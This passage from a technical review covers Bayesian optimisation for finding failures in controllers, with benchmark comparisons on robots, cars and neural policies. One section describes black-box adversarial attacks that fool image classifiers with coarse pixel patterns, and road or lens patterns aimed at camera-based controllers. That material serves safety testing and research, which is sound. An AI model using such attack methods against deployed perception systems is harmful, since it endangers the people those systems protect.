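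Thompson sampling draws one complete function at random from the Gaussian process and tests the perturbation where that function is lowest. If the errors at pushes A and B are independent, it would choose A about 84 per cent of the time and B the rest. It tests uncertain regions because their sampled margins are sometimes very low. It suits parallel testing, since eight draws usually give eight different queries. On a small grid with a deterministic simulator, it wastes queries by repeating tests. In the sensor example, it would repeat the offset of 0.5 in nearly half of all draws unless the program excluded perturbations already tried.

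Thompson sampling has weaker guarantees than the confidence-bound rule. Chowdhury and Gopalan's upper bound on its regret is about $\sqrt{d}$ times their bound for the confidence-bound rule. Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, prove that its worst searches can be much worse than its average ones. The level of regret that a search exceeds with probability $p$ can grow as a power of $1/p$ under Thompson sampling, but only logarithmically in $1/p$ under the confidence-bound rule. This is a reason for caution if the tester can run only one search.

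Experiments have not shown any one rule to be clearly best. Srinivas and colleagues found no significant difference between their confidence-bound rule and expected improvement on temperature readings from 46 sensors. Probability of improvement matched their rule on synthetic functions and on data from 357 traffic sensors. Chowdhury and Gopalan found that their own confidence-bound rule performed best on functions that fitted the kernel, but expected improvement and probability of improvement did better on two standard test functions that did not fit it. They conjecture that confidence bounds and Thompson sampling are more sensitive to a badly chosen kernel. Thompson sampling performed best on two sets of real sensor data. All these comparisons measured cumulative regret, which is not what a tester minimises.

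Ramezani and colleagues measured how often a search found a failure within 1,000 simulations. They tested different selection rules in the same local search method, TuRBO, and ran it 20 times on each problem. Averaged over the 24 problems discussed in detail, the success rates were 79 per cent for the lower confidence bound, 76 per cent for Thompson sampling, 76 per cent for probability of improvement with a target of −1, and 71 per cent with a target of 0. These differences are small compared with the variation between problems. On a 40-variable problem labelled CC4, the confidence bound succeeded in 95 per cent of runs, Thompson sampling in 45 per cent, and probability of improvement with a target of 0 in none. On a requirement that a gearbox be in exact gears at set times, whose score is flat almost everywhere, the confidence bound succeeded in 25 per cent of runs and Thompson sampling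 in 45 per cent.

This evidence slightly favours the lower confidence bound, so it is a reasonable default. If it makes no progress after a few dozen queries, alternating it with another rule requires no extra queries.

A tester who suspects where the failures are can build that suspicion into the rule. Ramezani and colleagues tried πBO, which multiplies the acquisition value by a prior weight raised to the power $\beta^*/j$, where $\beta^*$ is the tester's confidence in the prior and $j$ is the number of the query. Their prior made values at the ends of each range four times as likely as those in the middle. With $\beta^* = 10$, that preference is a factor of 4 at query 10 but only 1.15 at query 100, so a wrong prior has less influence on later queries. The multiplication makes sense only for acquisition values that are never negative, such as expected improvement. A lower bound can be positive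 or negative, so multiplying it by the weight would favour some perturbations and penalise others for no reason.

### When to stop

Ramezani and colleagues use the simplest stopping rule, which ends the search at the first negative margin or after 1,000 simulations. The tester's computing budget determines the simulation limit, so reaching it does not by itself show how thoroughly the search has covered the perturbations.

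Ghosh and colleagues also stop when the lowest bound anywhere rises above zero. If their assumptions about the norm and the noise hold, every margin is then positive with probability at least $1-p$, and they call the system verified. In the sensor example, after a third run at offset 1 with a margin of 0.10, a multiple of 2 makes all the bounds positive, both on the grid points and between them, so the search would stop after three simulations. With a multiple of 3.6, the bound at −1 is −0.33, and the search would continue. Neither multiple would reveal a fall confined to offsets between 0.65 and 0.75, because the model predicts 0.13 ± 0.05 at 0.7. A small multiple chosen to speed up the search should therefore never be used in this stopping rule.

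Srinivas and colleagues suggest no stopping rule, so Wabersich and Toussaint propose their own. They compute how much lower the search could still plausibly go, using one standard deviation:

$$e_t = \min_\delta\big[\mu_{t-1}(\delta) - \sigma_{t-1}(\delta)\big] - \min_\delta \mu_{t-1}(\delta).$$

Before the third query in the sensor example, the first minimum is 0.02 and the second is 0.20, so the potential improvement is 0.18. After the run at offset 1, the potential improvement on the five-offset grid is zero. The search stops when $e_t$ changes by less than 0.01 from one query to the next.

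This rule depends on the change in the potential improvement instead of its size, so it can end a search too early. If one query lands in an unpromising region, $e_t$ may be −0.18 twice in a row, and the search stops with most of the possible improvement untested. Requiring $e_t$ itself to stay close to zero for several queries would be safer.

### Tuning a robot against its worst case

Wabersich and Toussaint used the confidence-bound rule first to find difficult environments for a robot and then to improve the system. Neither system was a learned controller, but the method treats both as black boxes.

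In the first test, a simulated two-armed PR2 robot had to carry an object from one table to another past an obstacle. The search could shift the obstacle by up to 15 centimetres and the second table by up to 10. The cost combined planning time, execution time and the distance between the object and its goal, scaled to count equally. The search settled on the hardest arrangement after 22 simulations, with the obstacle at one end of its range and the table moved by 8 centimetres. The test included no comparison with random testing, which might also do well with only two variables.

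They then repeated the search for each of six motion-planning algorithms. The default planner, LBKPIECE, had the highest worst-case cost, 1.00, and RRTConnect had the lowest, 0.54. Testing all six planners in one fixed arrangement could have given a different ranking, because each planner has its own worst case.

The second test tuned two settings of a conventional controller for a triple inverted pendulum, three linked rods balanced on a cart. The cart had to move one metre sideways within 3.5 seconds while a disturbance affected its speed. An inner search varied the disturbance's rate of change, start time and duration to find the worst path tracking. An outer GP-UCB search chose the next pair of settings, scoring each pair by the inner search's result. The score was the model's smoothed estimate of the worst cost, which is less sensitive to noise than the single worst run.

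The nested method runs a whole search for every pair of settings, which multiplies the number of simulations. The test took 704. Wabersich and Toussaint compared the method with MiMaReK, an earlier method that they adapted to use GP-UCB. MiMaReK keeps a list of hard disturbances, tunes the settings against them, then finds the worst disturbance for the new settings and adds it to the list. MiMaReK took 696 simulations. In a more thorough search for bad disturbances afterwards, the nested method's settings performed about 3 per cent better, but one comparison with noisy simulations cannot establish that such a small difference is real.

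An outer search over the weights isn't feasible for a neural network with thousands of them. A growing list of hard disturbances should transfer more easily to such a network, because the tester can add them directly to the training. Inatsu avoids nesting differently, by fitting one Gaussian process to both the system's settings and its surroundings, so each simulation helps choose both. This is practical if there are only a few settings to tune.

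Anyone reimplementing the 2015 method should take $\beta_t$ from Srinivas and colleagues. For a finite set, Wabersich and Toussaint print

$$\beta_t = 2\log\!\left(\frac{|D|\,t^2\pi^2}{30}\right),$$

which agrees with the original only if $p = 5$, an impossible probability. They probably meant $p = 0.2$ and put the resulting factor of 5 in the denominator, since another constant in their formula for continuous ranges fits that value. For the third query in the sensor example, the printed formula gives a multiple of 2.3 and the corrected one 3.4. The smaller multiple is perfectly usable, but it does not carry the guarantee that the paper attaches to it. The plus sign in their pseudocode does more damage: with a multiple of 2, it would make the search repeat the offset of 0.5 forever.

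## Searching when the perturbation has many dimensions

Most of the examples so far had between one and six variables. A walking robot's state can have 29, and a sensor error that changes at every time step can have 100 or more. With that many variables, nearly all the allowed perturbations are far from any tested one, even after a few hundred queries. A Gaussian process with an ordinary length scale predicts little more than its prior mean for those perturbations.

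### Distances, edges and corners

Suppose every variable is scaled to run from 0 to 1. If two perturbations are drawn uniformly at random, their squared difference in each variable averages 1/6, so with $d$ variables the perturbations are typically $\sqrt{d/6}$ apart. The last column gives the squared-exponential correlation at that distance for a length scale of 0.5.

| Variables | Typical distance | Volume within 0.05 of a face | Corners | Correlation |
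|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 19% | 4 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 47% | 64 | 0.14 |
| 29 | 2.2 | 95% | 537 million | 0.00006 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 99.997% | about $10^{30}$ | $3 \times 10^{-15}$ |

*Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) calculates how many queries a Gaussian process needs before the result of one query helps predict the result of another. With 18 variables and a length scale of 0.5, the model treats about the first 3,000 queries as practically independent. With 24 variables, 5,000 queries are still not enough.

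Uncertainty is highest at the edges of the box because tests can surround a point in the middle but not one in a corner. For example, a search over six variables might use the sensor example's prior mean of 0.4 and standard deviation of 0.3, and start with one query at the centre that gives a margin of 0.4. The lower bound, set two standard deviations below the predicted mean, is then −0.08 in the middle of a face and −0.20 in a corner. The search therefore tests a corner next, and it keeps to the corners and edges if the margins stay near 0.4. Testing the 64 corners alone would use about a third of 200 available queries.

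Edges are worth searching because worst cases often lie at the limit of the budget, but there are too many to search them all. A low margin also draws the search away from them. If one query returns 0.1 and the others give the model no information about the area around it, the lowest bound is −0.27, about 0.63 away from that query. This is 0.07 lower than the bound at an untested corner. With a multiple of 6.8, the theoretical value for a six-variable grid at the 200th query, the difference shrinks to 0.02, and both bounds are near −1.6.

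Expected improvement keeps its queries even closer to the best one so far. Hvarfner and colleagues proved that it does not waste queries on the boundary when the model has learned almost nothing, although many researchers believed that it did so in problems with many variables. In the example above, the next query must have a correlation of at least 0.54 with the best one, which puts it within a distance of 0.55. Hvarfner and colleagues also found that the search usually starts randomly and then stays local for a long time, even in some problems with only six variables.

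With 29 variables, after one query at the centre, the lower bounds at a corner and at a typical random point differ by only 0.00002. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025) point out in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* that confidence bounds and expected improvement are both flat across such unexplored regions. The optimiser that looks for the best acquisition value then has no slope to follow and returns one of its random starting points, so at this stage the tester fits a Gaussian process but still tests at random.

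Every remedy makes the problem smaller by assuming something about the margin, and each one misses failures that break its assumption.

### Describing a disturbance by a few control points

A tester can use ten variables instead of 100 to describe a force or sensor error that varies over 100 time steps. The search chooses the value at ten evenly spaced moments, called control points, and straight lines fill in the values between them. The typical distance between two perturbations then falls from 4.1 to 1.3.

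As with the fixed segments in the steam condenser test, the search will miss any failure that needs faster changes than the spacing allows. A tester who suspects a resonance can instead search over two variables, the frequency and amplitude of a rapid oscillation.

Straight lines also keep the disturbance within its limits, because any value between two permitted values is itself permitted. A smooth curve can exceed them. For example, if the limits are ±1 and four neighbouring control points are −1, 1, 1 and −1, a standard cubic curve through them rises to 1.25 in the middle. Clipping the curve keeps it within the limits, but different sets of control points can then produce the same disturbance.

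### Leaving variables out

If only a few of the variables affect the margin, the tester can search those and fix the others at their normal values. A simple screening test changes one variable at a time. For 29 variables this takes 59 runs, one with every variable at its normal value and two for each variable.

Screening variables one at a time fails when they matter only in combination. Suppose the margin is $0.5 - 0.8ab$, where $a$ and $b$ range from −1 to 1 and are normally zero. Changing either variable alone leaves the margin at 0.5, so screening would discard both, even though setting both to 1 lowers the margin to −0.3.

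The surrogate can also select variables during the search. A very long length scale means that a variable hardly affects the margin, and the SAASBO method uses a prior that favours such length scales for all but a few variables. The prior makes it unlikely that a variable matters but doesn't rule it out, so later queries can bring the variable back. Hvarfner and colleagues found that SAASBO performed best on average on test functions in which only four or six variables mattered. However, fitting the model is slow. On a task with 388 variables, a single fit could take more than five minutes late in the search, so they refitted the model only every fourth query. That delay is tolerable when each simulation takes an hour, but too long when simulations take a second.

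### Random embeddings and the braking car

REMBO, a method published in 2016, searches a few random combinations of the variables. The program draws a random matrix $A$ once, searches over a short list of numbers $z$, and runs the simulator on

$$\delta = A z.$$

With 100 variables and five numbers in $z$, the matrix has 100 rows and five columns. The method works if the margin depends on only a few directions in the full space, because a large enough random subspace will usually allow some movement along each of them.

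The limits on the perturbation cause most of the difficulty. *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that REMBO clips any perturbation that falls outside these limits. If the entries of $A$ are standard normal and each variable runs from −1 to 1, a $z$ of length 1 puts about 32 of 100 variables outside their limits, and a $z$ of length 2 puts about 62. Many different values of $z$ then give nearly the same perturbation, which misleads the surrogate. A later method, HeSBO, avoids clipping by making each variable a copy of one number in $z$, sometimes with its sign reversed. Another, ALEBO, searches only values of $z$ that need no clipping.

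Ghosh and colleagues tried random embedding on their braking car, which used a simple linear controller rather than a learned one. The car takes 100 readings of the obstacle's position, and each may differ from the true value of 5 metres by up to 0.5 metres. They compared a GP-LCB search over all 100 readings, the same search in a compressed space, and random testing. Each method had 250 runs, and the experiment was repeated 10 times. The full search found the most failures on average, followed by the compressed search and then random testing. Results got worse as the compression increased. The worst margin averaged −0.0138 with the full search and −0.0067 with random testing, so the car overran the obstacle's position by about 1.4 and 0.7 centimetres respectively.

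The problem is unusually easy, so this result is weaker evidence for searching in all 100 dimensions than it looks. While the acceleration stays within its limits, the car's position at each moment is a weighted sum of the readings plus a constant. The margin is therefore lowest at a corner of the box, where every reading is at one of its limits. If a more distant reading always moves the car further forward, that corner has all 100 readings at 5.5 metres. A search over one constant sensor offset would find that corner by testing the two ends of the range. Ghosh and colleagues did not include that search in the comparison.

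Random testing was also a weak baseline. When 100 readings vary independently, their errors mostly cancel, so the average error has a standard deviation of only 0.029 metres. The largest average error in 250 random tests would be about 0.08 metres, although an average of 0.5 metres is allowed.

Cancellation probably explains the poor results of compression too. With five numbers, HeSBO would make each number control about 20 readings, with roughly half of the signs reversed. Even the best values for the five numbers could produce an average error of only about 0.09 metres. REMBO's random matrix mixes signs in much the same way. The braking car nearly satisfies REMBO's assumption, because one weighted sum of the readings largely determines the margin, but the perturbation limits prevent a search in a random subspace from changing that sum much. The result is therefore evidence against random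 compression, but not against control points or a constant offset, which a tester chooses from knowledge of the sensor.

### Adding up small functions

An additive model splits the variables into small groups and treats the margin as a sum with one term per group:

$$\varphi(\delta) = \sum_j f_j(\delta_{(j)}), \qquad k(\delta, \delta') = \sum_j k_j(\delta_{(j)}, \delta'_{(j)}).$$

Here $\delta_{(j)}$ is the part of the perturbation in group $j$. Each $f_j$ depends on only one or a few variables, so learning it takes far fewer queries than learning a function of all of them. If two perturbations agree in one group, a query at one tells us something about the other, however much their remaining variables differ. The braking car fits this model well, since each reading adds its own term to the car's position.

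Falls often don't fit an additive model. Suppose a robot's margin is 0.4 normally, 0.25 with a push and 0.25 with a sensor error. An additive model that puts the push and the sensor error in separate groups predicts a margin of 0.10 when both occur. If the robot can correct either alone but not both, the true margin might be −0.3. Most specifications also take a minimum over time, which breaks additivity because the moment that determines the margin can change with the perturbation.

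The tester also needs to know which variables belong together. Some methods learn the groups from the queries. According to Xu and colleagues, later work found that groups learned from little data can be wrong and keep the search in a poor region, and it got better results by drawing the groups at random. Learned groups may therefore not describe the system accurately.

### Searching near the best result

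TuRBO searches a smaller box, the trust region, around the point with the lowest margin found so far, rather than modelling the whole box. The trust region grows after a run of improvements and shrinks after a run without any. In the version that Hvarfner and colleagues describe, its sides start at 0.8 times the length scale and halve each time it shrinks. Because the region is small, every point in it is close enough to the tests already run there for the surrogate to make useful predictions.

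TuRBO usually picks its queries by Thompson sampling. Papenmeier and colleagues explain that it creates candidates from the best perturbation by changing each of the $d$ variables with probability $20/d$, or always if $d$ is 20 or less. With 100 variables, a candidate therefore changes about 20 and keeps the rest, which makes the search even more local.

Trust regions work when a near-failure is close to a failure and the margin declines on the way. They don't work when the best result lies in a dip where the margin never reaches zero and the real failure is elsewhere. Restarting helps, but each restart covers very little of the space. A trust region with sides 0.4 times as long as the box's fills 0.4 per cent of a six-variable box and about three trillionths of a 29-variable one. If such a search finds nothing, the tester has learned only about a few small neighbourhoods. This matters less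 to someone who needs only one failure, and Ramezani and colleagues used TuRBO for that purpose in the comparison of selection rules described earlier.

### Kernels for balls

BOCK (2018) suits a budget that is an $L_2$ ball. It multiplies a kernel for a push's magnitude by a kernel for its direction. The direction kernel depends on the angle between two pushes, so it solves the earlier problem by treating pushes at 1 degree and 359 degrees as 2 degrees apart.

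This geometry also makes BOCK search less near the boundary. Half the volume of a 29-dimensional ball lies in the outer 2.4 per cent of its radius. BOCK treats the radius as one variable, so this shell takes up only 2.4 per cent of that variable's range, and the region near the centre takes up a larger share of the search space than of the ball's volume.

That helps if good solutions lie near the centre, as they may when an engineer tunes a machine around sensible settings. In testing, the worst cases are more likely to lie far from the centre, because larger disturbances usually do more harm. If the margin always falls as the push grows, it's simpler to fix the magnitude at its limit and search only the directions. This removes one variable and misses failures only when a medium push does more harm than a large one, for instance because the large one triggers a recovery step.

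### Coarse patterns on camera images

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, too many for any of these methods without further compression. But neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and a perturbation that changes them by similar amounts can still fool an image classifier. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (Shukla, Willmott and colleagues, 2019) therefore attacks classifiers by searching for a small pattern and enlarging it.

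For one classifier, the search chose an 18-by-18 pattern with three colour channels, or 972 numbers. The program enlarged it by nearest-neighbour interpolation, which turned each cell into a block about 12 pixels wide. It then limited the change in every pixel to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, added the result to the image and ran the classifier. The score was positive only if a wrong label became more probable than the right one. The surrogate, which used a Matérn kernel, was fitted to the small patterns, and the search used expected improvement to pick the next one.

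The results below are for 10,000 images, with 200 queries per image. Each row lists the rival with the highest success rate, and the averages count only successful attacks.

| Classifier | Bayesian attack: success | Average queries | Best rival: success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 74.2% | 17 | 72.3% | 79 |
| Inception-v3 | 81.6% | 13 | 70.8% | 80 |
| VGG16-bn | 63.0% | 22 | 62.1% | 45 |

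These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they are weaker evidence for Bayesian optimisation than they seem. The median successful attack took 6 queries on each of the three classifiers. Each search started with five random patterns, and the program checked for success only after that, so at least half of the successful attacks ended at the first query that the surrogate chose. Most of the success may be due to the coarse patterns rather than to Bayesian optimisation. None of the three rival methods drew coarse patterns at random, a comparison that would have settled the question.

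The compression also limits what more queries can achieve. Beyond 1,000 queries per image, two rival attacks did better than the Bayesian attack. On small images of handwritten digits, coarser patterns worked better than the full 784 pixels, but a pattern of only nine numbers had a lower success rate. Ru and colleagues published a related attack in 2020 that also searches over the amount of compression.

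In *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Shukla, Sahu and colleagues attacked classifiers that return only a label. They searched low-frequency patterns as well as coarse blocks, and reported success rates 2 to 10 times those of the best existing attacks with a tenth to a twentieth of the queries. Their score was 0 for a wrong label and −1 for the right one, so it gave the search little guidance before the first success, as a crash-or-no-crash score does. The choice of patterns must therefore explain most of the success here too.

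All these attacks were on classifiers, where each query submits one image and returns one label. A controller sees a new image at every step and can recover from a bad one, so the success rates and query counts don't carry over to a closed loop. The idea of a coarse pattern does carry over when the pattern stays in front of the camera, as with dirt on a lens. The tester could search over a 7-by-7 grid of dark patches, which has 49 variables, and score each pattern by the safety margin of the whole run. If the pattern is painted on the road, its image grows and moves as the car approaches, so the tester should perturb the road and let the simulator draw the images.

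### The case for an ordinary Gaussian process

Until 2024, most researchers thought that ordinary Bayesian optimisation stopped working at around 20 variables. Hvarfner and colleagues blamed the failures on the default prior on length scales. In standard software, this prior favours short length scales however many variables there are, which amounts to assuming that the function becomes more complicated with each added variable. Hvarfner and colleagues instead used a prior whose most probable length scale grows with $\sqrt{d}$, as the distances between points do. This length scale is 0.5 for six variables, 1.1 for 29 and 2.0 for 100. At these values, two random points have a squared-exponential correlation of 0.14 in every row of the table at the start of this section.

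With this change and LogEI, a numerically stable form of expected improvement, the ordinary method matched or beat TuRBO on four tasks with 12 to 32 variables. On five larger tasks, with 124 to 6,392 variables, it clearly won two and came first or second on the others. A great advantage is that the tester does not have to guess a subspace, a grouping or a set of important variables.

Xu and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion and traced the earlier failures to the fitting program. The program adjusts the length scales by following the gradient of the marginal likelihood, and when all the queries look unrelated, that gradient is too small for the computer to represent. With a starting length scale of 0.5, fitting failed from 200 variables upward with the squared-exponential kernel and from 400 upward with the Matérn 5/2 kernel. Starting at $\sqrt{d}$ fixed most of these failures.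 A tester can check for this problem by comparing the fitted length scales with their starting values. If they have not moved, they probably carry no information about the margin.

Other researchers agree that the simple method works but disagree about why. Papenmeier and colleagues attribute its success at around 1,000 variables to local search instead of a good model. In the method of Hvarfner and colleagues, half of the initial candidates for each query are small changes to the best point so far, so the search is partly local. *BO-Arena* (Doumont, Christie and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on six tasks with 60 to 6,392 variables. Removing the candidates near the best point made no difference in the tasks it examined, and adding trust regions did not help. Including such candidates or trust regions therefore seems unnecessary once the length scales are long enough, although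 the search may still move in small steps without them.

Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, replaced the usual kernel with a simpler, linear one and matched the leading methods on tasks with 60 to over 6,000 variables. They first had to map the box-shaped search space onto a sphere. They prove that without this mapping, a linear model always puts at least one variable of the next query at its limit if the rule for choosing queries favours better predictions and greater uncertainty, as confidence bounds do. This is a defect for most optimisation, but on the braking car it would lead the search directly to the kind of perturbation that causes the worst failure.

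The success of a linear model suggests that performance on the benchmark tasks depends more on following a general slope than on finding a narrow dip. Two of the tasks, Ant and Humanoid, tune a robot's controller to make it walk better. None searches for a disturbance that makes a finished controller fail, and the main results use LogEI instead of a confidence bound. The ranking also depends on the tasks. In *BO-Arena*, a different method won by a wide margin on each of three artificial test functions. The evidence supports trying an ordinary Gaussian process with scaled length scales first, but it does not justify assuming that this method will find rare falls.

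A tester with 100 variables should still look for a physical description with ten, since no kernel can supply the physical knowledge this requires. If 30 or more variables remain, it is sensible to combine the scaled model with a few trust-region searches started from the nearest failures. Random tests should use the same reduced description, so that any gain from reducing the variables is not attributed to the surrogate.

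Longer length scales also make the model more confident between tests. With 29 variables and a length scale of 1.1, two perturbations that differ by 0.1 in one variable have a correlation of 0.996. As with one variable, the model's predictions would give almost no sign of a fall confined to such a narrow range. Stopping when every lower bound is positive is therefore especially unsafe.

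## Results against random testing and other black-box searches

How many queries Bayesian optimisation saves depends on the search method it replaces. Boloor and colleagues found more bad patterns of road lines with it than with random search. But for one of the valley-car policies in Ghosh and colleagues' study, a search with a single surrogate found fewer failures than random testing. Results from larger comparisons are equally varied.

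The main alternatives to Bayesian optimisation are random sampling, simulated annealing, line search and CMA-ES, the evolutionary method that Zhao and colleagues used. Simulated annealing makes small random changes to the current perturbation and sometimes accepts a worse one, but less often as the search goes on. Line search picks a random line through the allowed set and looks for the lowest margin along it. None of these methods fits a Gaussian process, so they take almost no time to choose the next query.

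### Twenty trained policies

Xiong and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation with random sampling on 20 policies trained by reinforcement learning. Fifteen of the policies control one of four simulated robots (the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah, the Ant and the Humanoid). The other five control a pendulum, a platoon of four cars, a platoon of eight cars, a helicopter and an F-16.

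The Bayesian search started from a safe run and shifted the state at one moment, within the budget $\varepsilon$. It searched each moment separately, trying 10 random shifts and then 30 chosen by expected improvement. A run of 1,000 steps therefore took 40,000 simulations, the same as the number of random runs for each policy. The totals differ only for the pendulum, where the Bayesian search used 8,000 simulations, and for the eight-car platoon, the helicopter and the F-16, where it used 80,000 each.

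The table gives the percentage of runs that failed for nine of the policies. The abbreviation after each robot's name is the training algorithm.

| Policy | Random | Bayesian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, SAC | 2.82 | 14.83 | 5 |
| HalfCheetah, ACKTR | 0.90 | 14.54 | 16 |
| HalfCheetah, A2C | 0.36 | 9.43 | 26 |
| HalfCheetah, SAC | 4.40 | 5.88 | 1.3 |
| Hopper, TRPO | 1.71 | 1.97 | 1.2 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 0.38 | 2.00 | 5 |
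| Pendulum, DDPG | 0.03 | 8.72 | about 300 |
| F-16, PPO | 0.01 | 2.60 | about 260 |
| Helicopter, DDPG | 0.00 | 0.26 | – |

The Bayesian search had the higher failure rate on all 20 policies. For the 15 robot policies, the median ratio was about 7.

The perturbation budgets explain part of this pattern. For each robot, Xiong and colleagues started with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and ran 1,000 random perturbations against every available policy. If any policy had no failures, they raised $\varepsilon$ by 0.0005 and tried again. The HalfCheetah's budget reached 0.02 after 38 increases, while those of the Hopper and the Humanoid stayed at 0.001. This procedure guarantees that random sampling can find failures. If a share $p$ of random runs fail, the first failure takes $1/p$ runs on average. For the Ant trained with SAC, that is only 35 runs. The Bayesian search starts with 10 random runs, so it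 can save about 25 at most.

For the other five policies, the limits came from the benchmarks, and random failures were mostly much rarer. Finding the first failure would take about 3,300 random runs for the pendulum and roughly 10,000 for the F-16. For the helicopter, random sampling found at most one or two failures in 40,000 runs, while the Bayesian search found about 200 in 80,000. In these cases, the Bayesian search clearly saves enough runs to be worthwhile.

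Slight variations on one bad shift can inflate these percentages, as with the painted road lines. The percentages also do not measure how severe the worst failure was or how soon the first one appeared. The Hopper trained with TRPO shows a different limitation. If the robot were so unstable at 2 per cent of moments that any shift made it fall, and no shift did so at any other moment, both methods would have a failure rate of 2 per cent, however good the search. To distinguish this case from others, a tester would need the number of moments at which each method found at least one failure.

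The Humanoid's state has 47 numbers, too many for a search of 40 runs, so Xiong and colleagues first selected a subset. They ran the attack on the whole state, then trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to separate safe runs from unsafe ones. They kept the nine variables that contributed most to the separation and repeated the search on those. The method therefore needs the preliminary runs on the whole state as well as those of the final search. Random sampling over the same nine variables would have been a useful comparison.

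They also used the failures to build a defence, in which a trained classifier detects states that lead to failure and a second policy, trained for safety, then takes over. For the Humanoid, this prevented 92 per cent of the failures in attacks on the original policy, but a new search against the defended controller found only 23 per cent fewer unsafe states than before. The defence worked better elsewhere, and the new search found no unsafe states for the pendulum, the eight-car platoon or the helicopter. Replaying old failures can therefore make a repair look much better than it is, so testers should rerun the search after any repair.

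### Corners, lines and trust regions

For conventional controllers, Bayesian optimisation has been compared with stronger methods than random testing since 2017, when Deshmukh and colleagues applied it to cyber-physical systems. Ramezani and colleagues describe its performance in that work as comparable to that of CMA-ES. They also note that the search relied on a different random embedding for each example, with no clear advice on how to choose one. The standard benchmarks have changed since 2017.

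Their own comparison, published in its final form in 2025, covers 62 problems. Each method had up to 1,000 simulations to find a failure and 20 attempts at each problem. The Bayesian methods were ordinary Bayesian optimisation, the trust-region method TuRBO, and πBO with a prior favouring the ends of each range. The other methods were line search and a baseline that alternates between a corner of the box and a random point inside it, without using earlier results.

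Every method found a failure in nearly every attempt on 35 of the problems, and none ever found one on another three. The table gives the average success rates on the remaining 24, which Ramezani and colleagues divide by whether the baseline solved them easily.

| Method | 13 easier problems | 11 harder problems | All 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners and random points | 100% | 9% | 58% |
| Ordinary Bayesian optimisation | 97% | 16% | 60% |
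| πBO | 93% | 40% | 69% |
| Line search | 91% | 65% | 79% |
| TuRBO with a lower confidence bound | 79% | 80% | 79% |

These results suggest that a surrogate is not essential. The baseline found a failure in every attempt on 48 of the 62 problems. On the 24 problems that separated the methods, ordinary Bayesian optimisation did barely better than the baseline, and TuRBO only matched line search, which has no surrogate.

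The results behind the averages varied widely between problems. On the 40-variable problem CC4, which concerns the distances between five cars in a line, TuRBO succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts and line search in 10 per cent. On three 40-variable problems about an automatic transmission, both methods always succeeded, but line search needed 75 to 127 simulations on average and TuRBO needed 225 to 300.

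The methods' ranking depends largely on where the failures are. When there are many variables, ordinary Bayesian optimisation favours the edges of the search box, so it finds failures in corners quickly but misses those in the interior. TuRBO can miss failures in corners because its trust region may never reach them. Testers rarely know in advance where the failures are, so it makes sense to spend the first few dozen queries alternating between corners and random points, then give all the results to a trust-region search.

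### The neural network controllers

Six of the 62 problems involve neural network controllers. In four of them, the controller must move an object to within a tolerance of a target position quickly enough. The other two concern the steam condenser. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in successful attempts.

| Problem | Variables | Corners and random points | Ordinary Bayesian | TuRBO, lower bound | Line search |
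|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, tight tolerance | 12 | 100% (39) | 100% (145) | 100% (21) | 100% (25) |
| Position, tight tolerance | 3 | 100% (125) | 100% (7) | 100% (37) | 100% (65) |
| Position, loose tolerance | 12 | 100% (83) | 100% (283) | 10% (415) | 80% (253) |
| Position, loose tolerance | 3 | 0% | 35% (230) | 15% (570) | 45% (400) |
| Steam condenser | 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Steam condenser | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

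No method is best in every test. TuRBO, joint best on the 24 problems, was nearly useless for the loose tolerance. Ramezani and colleagues found that failures at this tolerance occur when at least some inputs are at their limits, where a trust-region search seldom samples. With 12 variables, ordinary Bayesian optimisation was the only search with a surrogate that always succeeded, but the baseline also always succeeded and needed less than a third as many simulations. Two networks are too few to show whether any particular search works better on learned controllers.

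The steam condenser shows that a search can find no failures even when the controller does fail. Eight methods, counting the variants of TuRBO, each made 20 attempts of 1,000 simulations on each of the two versions, and none of the 320,000 simulations produced a failure. Ramezani and colleagues cite earlier work that described the input as a series of regular pulses and found a failure by searching for the right period. The choice of input format therefore mattered more here than the choice among the eight search methods.

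### A competition and a language model

*ARCH-COMP 2025* (Khandait et al., 2025) reports that year's results for falsification tools. Each tool had 10 attempts at each requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The Bayesian entry, ConBO-LS, searches for an input that violates a system's combined requirements, using the dependencies between them.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) lists the best competition tool for each of 21 requirements. FReaK was best on 20 and ARIsTEO on one, so the Bayesian entry was best on none. FReaK also uses a surrogate, but it models how the system's outputs change over time rather than the margin. It can therefore learn from the whole trajectory of each simulation, whereas a Gaussian process fitted to the margin uses only one number per simulation and loses much of the information in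 the trajectory.

Uniform random sampling did surprisingly well, finding a failure in all ten attempts on 12 of the 21 requirements, although it never found one on six others. On CC5, another requirement for the line of cars, it needed 28.5 simulations on average, slightly fewer than ARIsTEO's 31.4.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues then replaced the search algorithm with a language model. Their program, LLM-Falsifier, repeatedly prompts the model with a description of the problem and the ten most recent results, asks for one new input and simulates it. With OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, it ranked first on 14 of the 21 requirements, including two ties. They allowed it only 100 simulations per attempt, to limit the cost. The comparison uses the competition's 2025 entries, not those of 2026, and omits the Bayesian entry's own figures, so it does not show how far ahead of Bayesian optimisation the language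 model was.

The table gives the average number of simulations for five of the requirements. Unless a cell gives a number of attempts, all ten succeeded.

| Requirement | LLM-Falsifier | FReaK | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds (AT1) | 1.0 | 4.8 | none |
| Low engine speed implies low road speed (AT6a) | 3.3 | 7.4 | 74.4 |
| Neural position controller (NN) | 97 (1 of 10) | 2.0 | 38.6 |
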